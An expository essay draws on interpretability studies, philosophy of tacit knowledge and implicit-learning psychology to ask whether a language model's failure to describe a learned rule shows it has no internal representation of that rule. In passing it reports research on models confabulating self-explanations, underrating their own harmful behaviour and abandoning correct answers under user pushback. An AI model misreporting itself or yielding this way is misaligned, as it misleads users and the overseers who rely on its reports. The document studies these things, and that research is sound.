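# Whether a model's failure to describe a learned skill shows that it has no internal representation of the task

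## The question, and the steps between a skill and a description of it

A large language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. These models can translate, do arithmetic, sort documents and write software, and they can also answer questions about how they do these tasks. A model's self-report is the text it produces about its own behaviour, method or internal state. Self-reports are often wrong. A model can perform a task well but describe its method badly or not at all. This failure might show that the model has no internal representation of the task, or it might have a much less interesting explanation.

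In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) tested whether GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020, could state a rule it had learned to apply. They gave it strings of five words or digits, such as "pig dog 4 cat lizard", each labelled True or False. The labels followed a simple unstated rule, such as that the string ends with a certain word, or that it contains a certain word and a digit. After extra training, the model labelled new strings correctly more than 90 percent of the time on ten such rules, even when the researchers added misspellings, capital letters and stray spaces. When asked for the rule, the model did not state it once in 200 tries. Training on correct explanations hardly helped, and the accuracy of its explanations stayed at zero for seven of the ten rules. When the rule was that the string ends with "sharp",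 the retrained model answered that it contained "sharp" and a noun.

A model's failure to say how it sorts is not enough, without further argument, to conclude that nothing inside it represents the rule. The philosopher Jerry Fodor attacked the same inference about human skills in the 1960s. GPT-3 is an old model, and its successor GPT-4 stated the rule about 72 percent of the time on the three kinds of rule it sorted best. But newer models also fail to describe things they do well, so the inference keeps coming up.

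### Inside a language model

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 in one common small model and 64 in a larger one. Each layer can also bring in information from earlier tokens. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule for a single layer as h₂ = h₁ + F(h₁), where h₁ is the vector before the layer, h₂ is the vector after it, and F is the layer's own computation. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Because each layer adds to the vector and leaves the old contents in place, a much later layer can read what an early layer wrote. An early layer can't use what a later layer writes, because it has already run. After the last layer, the model converts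 the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

A model's weights are the fixed numbers, set by training, that define each layer's computation. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input, so they change with each input. A model can therefore learn a task in two ways. Examples in the prompt don't change the weights, so whatever the model extracts from them must be in the activations. Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, changes the weights. A low-rank adapter is an efficient form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and learns a correction to them, which is the product of two thin matrices. For a 5,000 by 5,000 weight matrix, a rank-8 adapter has 80,000 numbers to learn instead of 25 million. It also keeps the new skill separate from the original weights, so researchers can remove the adapter layer by layer.

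To find out what a model's activations contain, researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that reads one piece of information from them. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model registers what a request requires, for instance that "What is Cristiano Ronaldo's current club?" needs up-to-date information from outside the model. Each probe takes the vector at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, multiplies each number by a learned weight, and answers yes or no based on the sum. On Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, three such probes together classified 94 percent of 920 new requests correctly. The model did substantially worse when it had to give the same classification in words after four worked examples.

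That gap is suggestive, but a probe shows only that someone can read the information. Baker, Lange and colleagues point out in *Use and usability* (2026) that a state can hold relevant information in an easily readable format and still play no part in what the system does. The information also isn't always specific to the model. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) compared ways of predicting when a model would fail on an item, and the average failure rate of five other models was a better predictor than any probe of the model's own activations.

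Causal questions need interventions. One is to add a vector to the activations, a technique that goes by the names of steering and injection. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded the activations of Claude Opus 4.1 on text in capital letters, subtracted its activations on a control text, and added the difference back in while asking the model whether it noticed an injected thought. The model answered that it did, and connected the thought with loudness or shouting. With a well-chosen layer and strength, detections of this kind occurred in about a fifth of trials. (A function vector is a vector that makes a model perform a whole task when researchers add it in this way.)

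The crudest intervention is ablation, in which researchers switch off a component and check whether the model loses the skill. Activation patching is more delicate. In an example from van Duijn and colleagues, the model first reads a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and continues with "Paris", then reads one about the Colosseum and does not. During the second run, the researcher replaces one component's activation with its value from the first. If the probability of "Paris" was 90 percent in the first run and 10 percent in the second, and the replacement raises it to 50 percent, that component has restored half of the difference. The result holds for that pair of prompts and that measure. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) repeats a warning from earlier work that patching reveals a causal contribution in one set-up but does not explain the whole algorithm.

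### What the inference could be denying

"Nothing inside represents how it sorts" can mean at least three things, and they differ a good deal in strength.

The strongest reading of the failure is that the model has no internal task representation, meaning no state that both carries information about which task to do and causes the model to do it. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives four conditions that together suffice for a representation: the state carries information about some feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. The rival explanation is that the model uses a look-up table of memorised answers. Performance on unfamiliar input distinguishes the two, and GPT-3 generalised, but unevenly. When Sherburn and colleagues held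 one kind of altered string out of training and then tested on it, the model stayed above 90 percent on all ten rules for one kind, six for another and only three for a third. None of this evidence relies on the model's self-reports. Yetman also notes that representations need not be accessible to introspection, so on this account a bad self-report is very weak evidence that the model lacks one.

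A model might have no internal representation of a behaviour even when that behaviour is stable. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) considers how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back. This rate follows from the weights, but it describes the model across many conversations, and there may be nothing in the activations that represents it while the model processes any single prompt. The paper offers this as a hypothesis and does not test it.

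A weaker reading is that the model lacks a stored description, a representation that spells out the steps or the rule. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, uses a scale from the philosopher Martin Davies. It runs from mere conformity, where behaviour happens to match the rule, up to explicit knowledge, where the system retrieves and applies a statement of the rule. Between them is tacit knowledge, where a structure inside the system guides the behaviour but the system contains no statement of the rule. Budding argues that neural networks do not have explicit knowledge of rules and that some language models do have tacit knowledge. If that is right, language models normally lack a stored description, even when they describe themselves well, so a failed report does not reveal the lack.

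The most modest reading concerns only the rule the tester had in mind. Perfect sorting does not show which rule a model uses. Sherburn and colleagues observe that a model which seems to look for "lizard" could be looking for either "lizard" or "zyrpluk", a made-up word that no test string contains. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes a real example, in which 79 small models learned to turn statements into yes/no questions. Every training sentence fitted two rules, "move the first auxiliary verb" and "move the auxiliary verb of the main clause". All 79 models were perfect on sentences of the training kind, but on sentences where the rules give different results, they split into two groups, one for each rule. A tester who looked for the main-clause rule in the first-auxiliary group would not find it, although those models follow a rule quite systematically.

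### From skill to report

Suppose that a model does represent its task. A correct report still depends on a chain of conditions:

1. Some state in the model represents the task.
2. The content of that state is what the question asks about.
3. The parts of the network that produce the report can reach it.
4. The model puts it into words.
5. The grader recognises those words as a correct answer.

A model can learn something closely related to what a question asks for without learning the content that would answer it. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026), fine-tuning taught a model to leave certain ingredients out of dishes. Compliance rose from 4 to 90 percent, while the model's score for listing its constraints fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. Yet the model's own verbal answers predicted which ingredients it would avoid better than a probe of its activations did. What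 the model had learned supported those predictions far better than it supported a list.

For a model to describe what it has learned, the information must sit in layers where its machinery for putting things into words can use it. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) used adapters to teach a model the invented tastes of fictitious characters, such as how much Gregor Samsa cares about the noise of a washing machine. The training data contained only choices. After 1,000 training steps, the model's choices correlated with the intended tastes at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only about 0.25. By step 3,000, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that the tastes had moved to earlier layers, where the existing machinery for verbal reports could use them. Someone who tested the model at step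 1,000 and inferred from its poor reports that it had no representation of the tastes would have been wrong, because one was already steering most of its choices.

When a model puts what it has learned into words, habits that have little to do with knowledge affect what it says. Blandfort and Pawar found that models' estimates of their own harmful behaviour were about 15 percentage points lower than their estimates for "capable AI agents in general". One model, Claude Sonnet 5, refused a question but answered it when the researchers turned on its reasoning mode. The form of the answer also matters. The GPT-3 model that never wrote down the right rule picked it from two options 84 percent of the time when the rule was that a string contains two given words. But when the rule was that a string does not start with a given word, it chose correctly only 8 percent of the time, far below the 50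 percent expected from guessing. Its choices therefore probably reflect the wording of the options at least in part, which makes the 84 percent weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it looks.

Graders also make mistakes. Sherburn and colleagues used GPT-4 to mark the answers, and it erred in roughly one case in twenty. A subtler problem is that a correct answer may not be the expected one. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) covers puzzles in which models complete a grid of cells and state the rule behind it. In three sets of results, between 19 and 36 percent of the stated rules were correct but not what the puzzle's author intended, so a grader who only compared answers with a key would fail all of them.

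Blandfort and Pawar describe a longer chain of eight links, which also covers faulty measurement of the behaviour and the possibility that asking changes it. They argue that a wrong self-prediction must come from a break in at least one link. Researchers often can't tell from the transcript which link broke, because different breaks can look alike from the outside. A confabulation (a plausible account that the model does not draw from the process it describes) can have the same wording as a sincere answer based on what people write about AI systems in general, or as a consistent misreport.

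A correct description doesn't show that every step between the skill and the description worked, either. Lindsey distinguishes accuracy, where the report matches the facts, from grounding, where the state it describes causes the report. A model that calls itself a transformer-based language model is accurate, but it may only be repeating its training. The same doubt applies to GPT-4's 72 percent. The labelled strings were in the prompt when the model stated the rule, so it could have worked the rule out from them without drawing on whatever it used to sort.

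## The philosophical dispute over skills that cannot be described

Philosophers were arguing about skilled people who can't explain what they do long before there were language models. Gilbert Ryle framed the debate in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), where he attacked what he called the "intellectualist legend", the view that to act intelligently is to consult a rule, or a fact about how the thing is done, and then act on it. Kremer argues in *Ryle's "Intellectualist Legend" in Historical Context* that real people held this view, and that Ryle offered a third position, mostly overlooked in recent debate, between it and its opposite.

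### Ryle's regress

Many people reason well without having studied logic, and they couldn't state the logicians' rules. An intellectualist can answer that they know the rules implicitly, but Ryle called this answer a shuffle. Samet (1980), in *Tacit Knowledge*, quotes the complaint that "a fool might have all that knowledge without knowing how to perform", while a sensible person might perform well without it. Ryle's case therefore only starts with the observation that skilled people can't state the rules. It depends mostly on the regress argument, which is meant to show that consulting rules couldn't explain skill even if people did it silently.

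The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives a reconstruction that comes down to four assumptions:

1. Whoever performs an action uses their knowledge of how to do it.
2. Knowing how to do something consists in knowing some proposition, such as a rule.
3. To use one's knowledge of a proposition, one must first contemplate it.
4. Contemplating a proposition is itself an action.

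By the fourth assumption, contemplating the rule requires know-how of its own. That know-how consists in knowing another proposition, which one must also contemplate, and so on, so nobody could ever begin to act. People do act, so at least one assumption is false, and Ryle rejected the second assumption.

The third looks weaker. The philosopher Carl Ginet pointed out in 1975 that a person leaving a room turns the knob and pushes the door automatically, using the knowledge that doors open this way without putting it into words, even silently. If so, the regress refutes the idea that people contemplate rules before acting but leaves open whether they use rules. Some scholars think this is all Ryle wanted to show.

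Another of Ryle's regress arguments, adapted from Lewis Carroll, is harder to escape. A student understands an argument's premises and conclusion but doesn't see that one follows from the other. The teacher adds the statement that if the premises are true, then the conclusion is true. The student accepts this too and still doesn't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher could keep adding statements forever, because the student lacks the ability to draw a conclusion, and no statement supplies that ability. The argument doesn't depend on conscious contemplation, so it applies equally to rules inside a brain or a machine. However many rules a system contains, some part of it must apply them without looking up another rule. This limits what stored rules can explain, but it doesn't show that there are none.

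### Fodor's little man

Jerry Fodor took the intellectualists' side. *The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation* (Fodor, 1968) begins with a deliberately silly theory in which a "little man who lives in one's head" keeps a library. When someone intends to tie their shoes, the little man fetches a volume entitled *Tying One's Shoes*. He reads the first instruction, which is to take the left free end of the shoelace in the left hand, and pushes a button marked with the same words. The button sets off "a series of wheels, cogs, levers, and hydraulic mechanisms", and the left hand closes on the lace. He works through the remaining instructions in the same way and puts the book back when he reads the word "end".

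An obvious objection is that this explains a person's skill by giving the same skill to a little man. Fodor replied that the explanation was in the instructions. They break shoe-tying into simpler acts in a certain order, which is a claim about how people do it that could be wrong. The little man stands in "pro tem", for the time being, for whatever psychological faculties apply the instructions. Fodor knew of no correct theory of those faculties, and thought that assigning their work to a little man at least made the gap explicit.

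The instructions themselves can be broken down. In Fodor's expanded version, the little man rings a shop foreman in charge of grasping shoelaces. The foreman supervises workers with narrower jobs, such as searching the incoming signals for traces of shoelace or flexing the fingers of the left hand. This can't go on forever, and in Fodor's theory it ends at elementary operations. An operation is elementary if the nervous system can perform it but can't perform any proper part of it. At that level, the button starts the machinery without anyone reading instructions, so the chain of consultations ends and Ryle's regress does not arise.

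Fodor also conceded a point to Ryle. He wrote that the library has a pamphlet on speaking Latin but none on speaking Latin fluently. If speaking well needed separate instructions, following those instructions well would need more, and the regress would return. People who speak Latin well follow the same pamphlet as people who merely speak it, but they follow it better. So even if the theory is right and an expert could read the whole pamphlet aloud to an interviewer, it wouldn't contain what makes the expert better than a beginner.

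Most people can't recite *Tying One's Shoes*, but this doesn't count against the theory under Fodor's criterion for tacit knowledge, which Samet quotes in full. The criterion applies to an organism that knows how to do X but can't explain how. If a certain sequence of operations would answer the question "How do you X?", and the best simulation of the organism does X by running through that sequence, then the organism tacitly knows the answer, and the sequence states what it knows. Being unable to explain is one of the conditions for tacit knowledge, so it can hardly be evidence against it. This is less of a trick than it sounds, because tying a shoe and explaining how to tie one are different skills, and the second needs a vocabulary and some access to what the hands are doing.

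Samet pointed out that whether people "can't explain how" they do something depends on the level of detail expected. A baseball pitcher can say a good deal about throwing a curveball, including how to grip the ball and when to break the wrist as the arm whips around. But nobody can explain how they do anything at the level of elementary operations. People would fail to give that explanation whether or not they had stored instructions, so their failure doesn't show which is the case.

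### What the reply leaves unproved

So far Fodor has only blocked a refutation. His positive argument that people do have such instructions was an inference from like effects to like causes. If a machine and an organism behave in the same way, and the machine does so by following instructions, then the organism probably follows instructions too.

Samet, who defends tacit knowledge of grammar on other grounds, thinks the inference fails. A computer can simulate a hurricane's winds accurately by running a program, but nobody concludes that the hurricane contains a program. Computers simulate everything by following instructions, so the instructions may belong only to the computer. A good simulation can suggest which operations take place in the original, but not that the original performs them by following a list of instructions.

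Fodor did have evidence about people themselves. Psychologists had found that people judge distance partly from texture gradients, the way the texture of a surface changes as it recedes, so something in the nervous system must do the equivalent of calculating a rate of change. Samet accepts that this is a better argument, but asks why a calculation in the nervous system should count as something the person knows. Fodor had justified that step by saying of the little man's manuals that "whatever is his is yours". Samet replies with a little man who owns a volume called *How to Control Oxygen Levels* and adjusts the breathing when the blood needs more oxygen. By the same reasoning, everyone would tacitly know the principles of respiration. Fodor later partly conceded the point, writing in *The Language of Thought* that such processes are "presumably not, in the most direct sense, attributable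 to the organisms themselves". The objection is serious if the question is what a person knows, but it matters less if the question is only whether some internal state carries the information, because the texture evidence supports that whether or not the person knows it.

The philosopher Gilbert Harman raised a related problem against Noam Chomsky, the linguist who held that speakers tacitly know the grammar of their language. A cyclist's movements obey the laws of mechanics, and one could build a model cyclist that keeps its balance by calculating from those laws. Harman took it as obvious that real cyclists don't know the laws, and asked why speakers should be different. Chomsky eventually answered that we should attribute rules to a person when, and only when, doing so helps explain the ability. That seems right but incomplete, and Samet calls it too vague because it is easy to invent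 a story in which hidden calculations explain how the cyclist balances.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that the rules are known, because it is simpler to suppose that they merely describe the behaviour. The same article compares rules to training wheels, which a child may need when learning to cycle but not afterwards. Rules might likewise help someone to learn a skill and then no longer be used.

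Some skills could also work without any stored theory. Stich and Nichols (1992), in *Folk Psychology*, compare two ways of predicting how a new plane will fly. An engineer can calculate the answer from aerodynamic theory, or build a model and test it in a wind tunnel. Someone who wants to predict another person's decision might have a similar choice. They could apply a tacit theory of human behaviour, or they could feed imagined beliefs and desires into their own decision-making system and take the output as a prediction instead of acting on it. With the second method, they would predict well but have no theory of behaviour to report. Stich and Nichols argue that people don't work this way, but they need further evidence to show it, because both accounts are consistent with people predicting well and being unable to say how.

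### States that fall short of belief

Some evidence for internal states that people cannot describe comes from experiments that control what information a person could be using. *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (Stich, 1978) describes one in which the vision scientist Bela Julesz showed people two copies of a random pattern of black and white dots, one to each eye. When the copies were identical, people saw a flat surface. When Julesz shifted a section of one copy sideways, they saw that section float in front of the rest or sink behind it. Because the dots were random, neither pattern contained any hint of depth. Only the difference between the two images could have produced the judgement, so something in the observers must have registered it, yet they couldn't say why some of the dots looked nearer. The design of the experiment therefore supports a hidden state without anyone's testimony.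 Researchers who study implicit learning try to show the same for rules that people pick up from examples. Julesz's experiment supports a state that carries information about the two images, but it gives no reason to think that the visual system contains a written procedure for comparing them.

Stich calls such states subdoxastic, meaning below the level of belief. They help cause beliefs but aren't beliefs themselves, and they lack two features of beliefs. The first is access, meaning that a normal, cooperative adult who believes something will generally say so when asked. The second is inferential integration, meaning that almost any belief can combine with others to support new conclusions. Someone who believes p, and then learns that if p then q, may well conclude q. Information about grammar doesn't seem to combine like that. A speaker whose language system carries a certain rule might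 read that this rule, if real, would prove Chomsky wrong, and still not conclude that Chomsky is wrong.

A person can have conscious access to a principle without using it in inference. *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, a later discussion with the same title as Stich's paper, considers a person who can become conscious of a grammatical principle and is disposed to judge it true, but doesn't infer anything from it. Stich's hardest case is an experiment by Eckhard Hess, in which men rated a photograph of a woman as more attractive after Hess had enlarged her pupils, but couldn't say what the difference was. Some of them might have noticed the pupils if they had been asked about them, but it is unclear whether the question would have uncovered an existing belief or caused them to form one. Stich prefers to say that it would have caused them to form one. The same doubt applies when an interviewer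 gets the right answer only after giving a hint.

According to Stich, if a cooperative person who understands the question cannot report a rule, that is good evidence that the person doesn't *believe* it. This leaves open whether a state below belief guides the behaviour. Stich says it is logically possible that speakers store every rule of their grammar and judge a sentence by trying to derive it from them, but he finds this "wildly implausible" as a claim about how people work.

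### Conforming to a rule, following it tacitly, and storing it

Much of this dispute is about where a system falls on Martin Davies's scale, which runs from merely conforming to a rule up to knowing it explicitly. For example, three machines could all sort strings by GPT-3's rule that a string is True if it ends with "sharp".

The first machine stores a long list of strings with their labels. Its answers on those strings conform to the rule, but nothing in the machine corresponds to the rule. The second has a component that responds to the last word and makes the machine answer True whenever that word is "sharp". It follows the rule tacitly, because one structure produces all the True answers, although the machine contains no sentence about last words. The third stores the rule explicitly as a line of text, "if the last word is 'sharp', answer True", and has a part that reads the line and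 carries it out.

The machines give the same answers for the listed strings, but altering their parts shows how they differ. Deleting an entry from the first machine's list changes one answer. Disabling the second machine's last-word component changes the answer for every string that ends with "sharp". Changing "sharp" to "lizard" in the third machine's line of text makes it sort by a new rule. None of this depends on whether a machine can report its rule. An engineer could fit the first machine with a screen that displays the rule, even though that machine doesn't use the rule, and leave the third without a screen.

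Davies turned the middle case into a definition in 1990. Budding explains its three conditions with a toy network that reads prompts about tourist attractions and answers "Paris" or "Berlin":

- *Semantic description.* The inputs and outputs must represent something, as a prompt about the Eiffel Tower does.
- *Causal systematicity.* When several transitions from input to output share a pattern of meaning, a single component must be a common cause of all of them. All prompts about the Eiffel Tower must reach "Paris" through the same component, which Davies calls a causal common factor.
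- *Syntactic structure.* Inputs that belong together must share a physical property that sends them to that component. (This has nothing to do with grammar.)

The second condition is the main one, and Davies can use it to answer an old objection from the philosopher W. V. Quine, that behaviour alone doesn't settle which of several sets of rules that fit it is the real one. Davies holds that the causal structure settles this, and an experimenter can test that structure by intervening. Changing a common factor should affect every case that depends on it, whereas a change in a network that has memorised its answers one by one affects only one case.

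Davies and Fodor use the word "tacit" differently. Fodor's volume on shoe-tying is strictly a stored description, a full set of instructions that its owner can't recite. Davies requires only a shared cause, with no text in it. This weaker claim is easier to support, and it avoids Samet's hurricane objection because the evidence has to come from tampering with the system itself, not with a simulation of it.

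A follower of Ryle may object that hidden rules only push the problem back, as Julia Tanney argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*. Rules can be followed well or badly, so if a preconscious mechanism always applies the right rule correctly, its success needs explaining as much as the original skill did. If the process is purely mechanical, Tanney doubts that it is thinking. Small, in *Ryle on the Explanatory Role of Knowledge How*, quotes Ryle's remark that applying rules "is not a process of considering propositions". Alva Noë, in *Against Intellectualism*, declines to defend Ryle's own regress argument but suggests that a closely related one would succeed.

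Intellectualists have tried to answer this objection by revising their account of what it is to know a rule. A pupil may know, from watching a swimming instructor point, that *that* is a way to swim, and still sink. On one version of intellectualism, the pupil knows the right fact but represents it in the wrong way. Carlotta Pavese compares the right way to a computer program, which breaks a task into the smallest operations the system can execute, so anyone who represents the task this way can also perform it. This is close to Fodor's library of instructions combined with the foremen who see them carried out. Critics complain that these practical representations assume the know-how they are supposed to explain.

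The complaint is a good objection to anyone who offers stored rules as a complete account of intelligence, but it does not show that the rules are absent. The same argument would imply that the third sorting machine has no rule, yet that machine plainly contains one and uses it through a part that nobody would call intelligent. Samet makes a similar point about a student who has learned the rules of formal logic. One can fairly ask how the student applies them, but that is no reason to deny that they help to explain what the student does.

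### Davies's definition applied to language models

Davies thought that neural networks fail the third condition of the test. They spread each piece of information over many units, and the pattern of activity across those units changes with context. The pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from the pattern in "a cup of coffee", so the two inputs share no property that could send them to the same component.

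Budding replies by relaxing the condition. Language models represent words and phrases with similar meanings as nearby vectors, and Budding argues that this is enough, because later processing tends to treat nearby vectors similarly even when they aren't identical. To argue that real models contain causal common factors, Budding relies on an experiment that Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022. Using a form of activation patching, they traced a model's answers to certain modules in the middle layers. They then altered the weights of one such module to change the city in which the model placed the Eiffel Tower. After an edit that moved the tower to Berlin, the model also wrote that one passes the Brandenburg Gate on the way there. Edits generally carried over to paraphrases and mostly left unrelated facts unchanged, roughly as one would expect if the model relied on a common factor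 rather than a list of memorised sentences.

Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Some edits failed to spread to paraphrases, some disturbed other facts, and the model, GPT-J, was an early one. More damagingly, Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that edits in other places worked about as well as edits in the place the tracing had picked out. A successful edit may therefore show only that a module can push the model towards a new answer, not that the old answer came from that module. The three sorting machines make the problem look easier than it is because each stores its rule in one known place.

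A critic can also object to the relaxed condition. Budding doesn't say how close two vectors must be to count as sharing a property, and without a threshold almost any network that handles paraphrases well might qualify. Budding attributes the grouping of similar inputs to the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors. But that layer processes each token separately, so it can't group differently worded sentences by their shared meaning. If the grouping happens gradually across the network, it is harder to say where the input ends and the common factor begins.

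The evidence is also about facts, such as where a tower stands, rather than skills like translating or sorting strings. Budding uses "rule" broadly enough to cover both, but we might learn little about how a model represents a task from a module that supplies "Paris". Function vectors are more relevant to a claim about skills because they concern whole tasks.

Meng and colleagues measured the edits by what GPT-J wrote, so their best example of tacit knowledge in Davies's sense is something that the model readily puts into words. Davies's definition doesn't mention reports, so whether a model meets it for a given rule doesn't depend on whether the model can describe that rule.

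## When a failed report counts as evidence

Long before anyone could question a language model, psychologists were studying people who do a task well but can't say how. Much of their disagreement is less about the skill than about whether the experimenter asked about what the person had learned and whether the question gave the person a fair chance to answer.

### Learning a grammar without being able to state it

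Arthur Reber published the classic experiment in 1967, and *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems* (Shanks and St. John, 1994) reviews it at length. Reber asked people to memorise strings of letters like MTTV and VXVRXR. The strings came from an artificial grammar, a small diagram of points and arrows with a letter on each arrow. Following the arrows from the start to an exit spells out a legal string. The participants then judged which of 44 new strings fitted the rules. They got 79 percent right, where guessing would have given about half, but they couldn't report the rules. Reber concluded that they had learned the rules unconsciously, and called this implicit learning.

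Alamia, Gauducheau and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing feedforward and recurrent neural network architectures with human behavior*, found much the same when people practised on 480 strings and learned after each one whether they had sorted it correctly. For the two simplest grammars, with 15 people each, accuracy rose above chance, but afterwards nobody could state any part of the rules. Accuracy rose again when the researchers handed out a printed diagram of the grammar, so whatever people had been using before was less useful than the diagram.

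Some researchers ask people how confident they are as well as what the rules were. *Implicit learning of unfamiliar tone sandhi patterns in lexical recognition* describes two such tests. The guessing criterion counts knowledge as unconscious if people answer above chance even when they say they are guessing. The zero-correlation criterion counts it as unconscious if their confidence is unrelated to their accuracy. In some grammar experiments, people sort items above chance while saying they are guessing. This is stronger evidence of unconscious knowledge than a failure to state the rules, because people don't need the vocabulary of grammar to say how sure they feel. But people also use the word "guess" for a weak hunch. *Evidence of automatic processing in sequence learning using process-dissociation* cites a distinction between a subjective threshold, below which people feel they know nothing,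 and an objective threshold, below which their answers show no knowledge either. Self-report probably measures only the subjective threshold.

Pawel Lewicki and colleagues reported a more striking case in 1987. A digit appeared in one of the four quarters of a screen, and people pressed the matching button as fast as they could. In each group of seven trials, the digit stood alone on the first six, and on the seventh people had to find it in a display of 36 digits. Its place on the seventh trial followed from its places on trials 1, 3, 4 and 6. People got faster over the course of 4,608 seventh trials, then slowed down when the researchers changed the rules so that the digit appeared in the diagonally opposite quarter. General practice can't explain the slowing, so people had learned something about where the digit would be. But none of them came close to stating a rule or could even say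 which four of the six earlier trials mattered.

### Reasons that people make up

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people may have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices, and that they give plausible reasons instead. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by picked the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked about position directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

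Nisbett and Wilson thought that such reasons come from common-sense theories about what usually causes a choice. They had 152 students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description did not detectably change the emotional impact that students reported, but 86 percent of those who had read it said that it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted that it would have almost the same effect. If people who never had an experience give the same account of it as people who did, the account probably doesn't draw on the experience.

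A correct answer can also come from a plausible guess. In an experiment by Norman Maier, people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach both at once. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord in motion, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third said that the moving cord had helped them. But Maier had first shown some people another hint, a weight twirling on a cord, which he had already found to be useless. All of these people credited the useless hint and denied that the moving cord had helped. The people who answered correctly may therefore have named the most plausible hint they saw, with no more insight into their own thinking than the others had.

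Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that most of these studies had asked for information that people never had in mind. On their account, people can report what they are attending to or still hold in short-term memory. If the question comes late, is vague, or concerns something they never attended to, they have to infer an answer. Ericsson and Simon also pointed out that people can't remember why they behaved differently from a group in another condition, because their thinking never included the comparison. Similarly, the effect of position on the choice of stockings shows up only across many shoppers, so no single shopper could find it by remembering one choice.

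Some apparent failures of report are also mistakes in scoring. Ericsson and Simon discuss an experiment in which people sorted cards into two piles while stating the rule they were following. In one condition, people placed about 72 percent of the cards correctly but stated an acceptable rule on only 48 percent of trials. Guessing explains this gap without any skill that people were unable to describe. Someone who guesses between two piles is right half the time, so people who knew the answer on 44 percent of trials and guessed on the rest would place 72 percent of the cards correctly. Dulany and O'Connell, who pointed this out, found that people put the card where they said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

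This is a good defence of what people say *during* a task, but a weaker one of explanations given afterwards. Ericsson and Simon also concede that steps people have repeated until they are automatic leave little in short-term memory to report. On their account, a failure to describe a skill means less the better practised the skill is. They quote the psychologist Karl Duncker, who wrote that a record of someone thinking aloud is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains", and not for what it omits.

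### Asking for the right information, in a way that can find it

Shanks and St. John turned complaints like these into two requirements for claiming that people are unaware of what they have learned. The information criterion requires the awareness test to cover the information people actually use to perform the task. The sensitivity criterion requires the test to be able to detect all the relevant conscious knowledge. One way to meet the sensitivity criterion is to make the test as similar as possible to the task, so that it provides the same cues and differs only in its instructions.

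Lewicki's experiment probably meets neither. To count as aware, people had to give at least one complete pattern, with the digit's places on the four important trials and its resulting place on the seventh. They could have got faster by knowing much less. If the digit was in quarter A on trial 6, then on trial 7 it was twice as likely to appear in A or D as in B or C. Noticing only that would have given someone an advantage, but the experimenters would have scored an accurate report of it as a failure.

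The interview also lacked almost all the cues that might have helped people remember. During the task they could see the divided screen, had their fingers on the keys and had just made the previous response. In the interview they had to produce the patterns from memory. People often recognise things they can't recall, and in one comparison recognition tests detected items that free recall had missed, but free recall detected none that recognition tests had missed. Some people may also have thought the question was about complete rules and so not mentioned their half-formed hunches.

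None of this shows that Lewicki's subjects were aware of anything. Shanks and St. John describe a better test of awareness, which Pierre Perruchet and colleagues ran when they repeated a similar experiment that Lewicki and colleagues had published in 1988. Perruchet's team found that people got faster almost entirely because some movements of the target were rarer than others, and people could learn which ones were rare without learning the rules. When the team occasionally stopped to ask where the target would appear next, people were right 56 percent of the time on the trials that the rules governed, compared with 33 percent expected from guessing.

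People who say they know nothing about a pattern sometimes really haven't learned it. In another button-pressing experiment, the target followed a repeating sequence of ten positions, DBCACBDCBA, and people who reported no knowledge of the sequence still got faster. But B and C each appear three times in the sequence and A and D only twice, so Shanks and colleagues gave another group an irregular series with the same frequencies. People who had seen the real sequence but reported no knowledge of it sped up no more than this control group, so they had apparently learned little beyond which positions were common. They may have picked up somewhat more, since they later predicted the sequence better than newcomers, with 5.7 correct out of the first ten against 2.7. The control group was needed to show that their reports were roughly right.

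Shanks and St. John similarly concluded that people who study artificial grammars often can't state the rule because they never learned one. They learned fragments, such as which pairs of letters occur together, and perhaps some whole strings. When Perruchet and Pacteau showed people pairs of letters after training, only 3 of 25 old pairs seemed less familiar than any new pair. People were also much better at rejecting strings that contained an illegal pair than strings that put legal pairs in an illegal order, as one would expect if they knew the pairs but not the grammar. Servan-Schreiber and Anderson found the same with slightly longer chunks. Their subjects wrongly accepted half of the strings that put legal chunks in an illegal order, but only 26 percent of those that contained an illegal chunk. A simple computer model that stored chunks did about as well as people.

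This may also explain why the printed diagram helped people in Alamia's experiment, since it would have helped them little if they already had the whole grammar in their heads.

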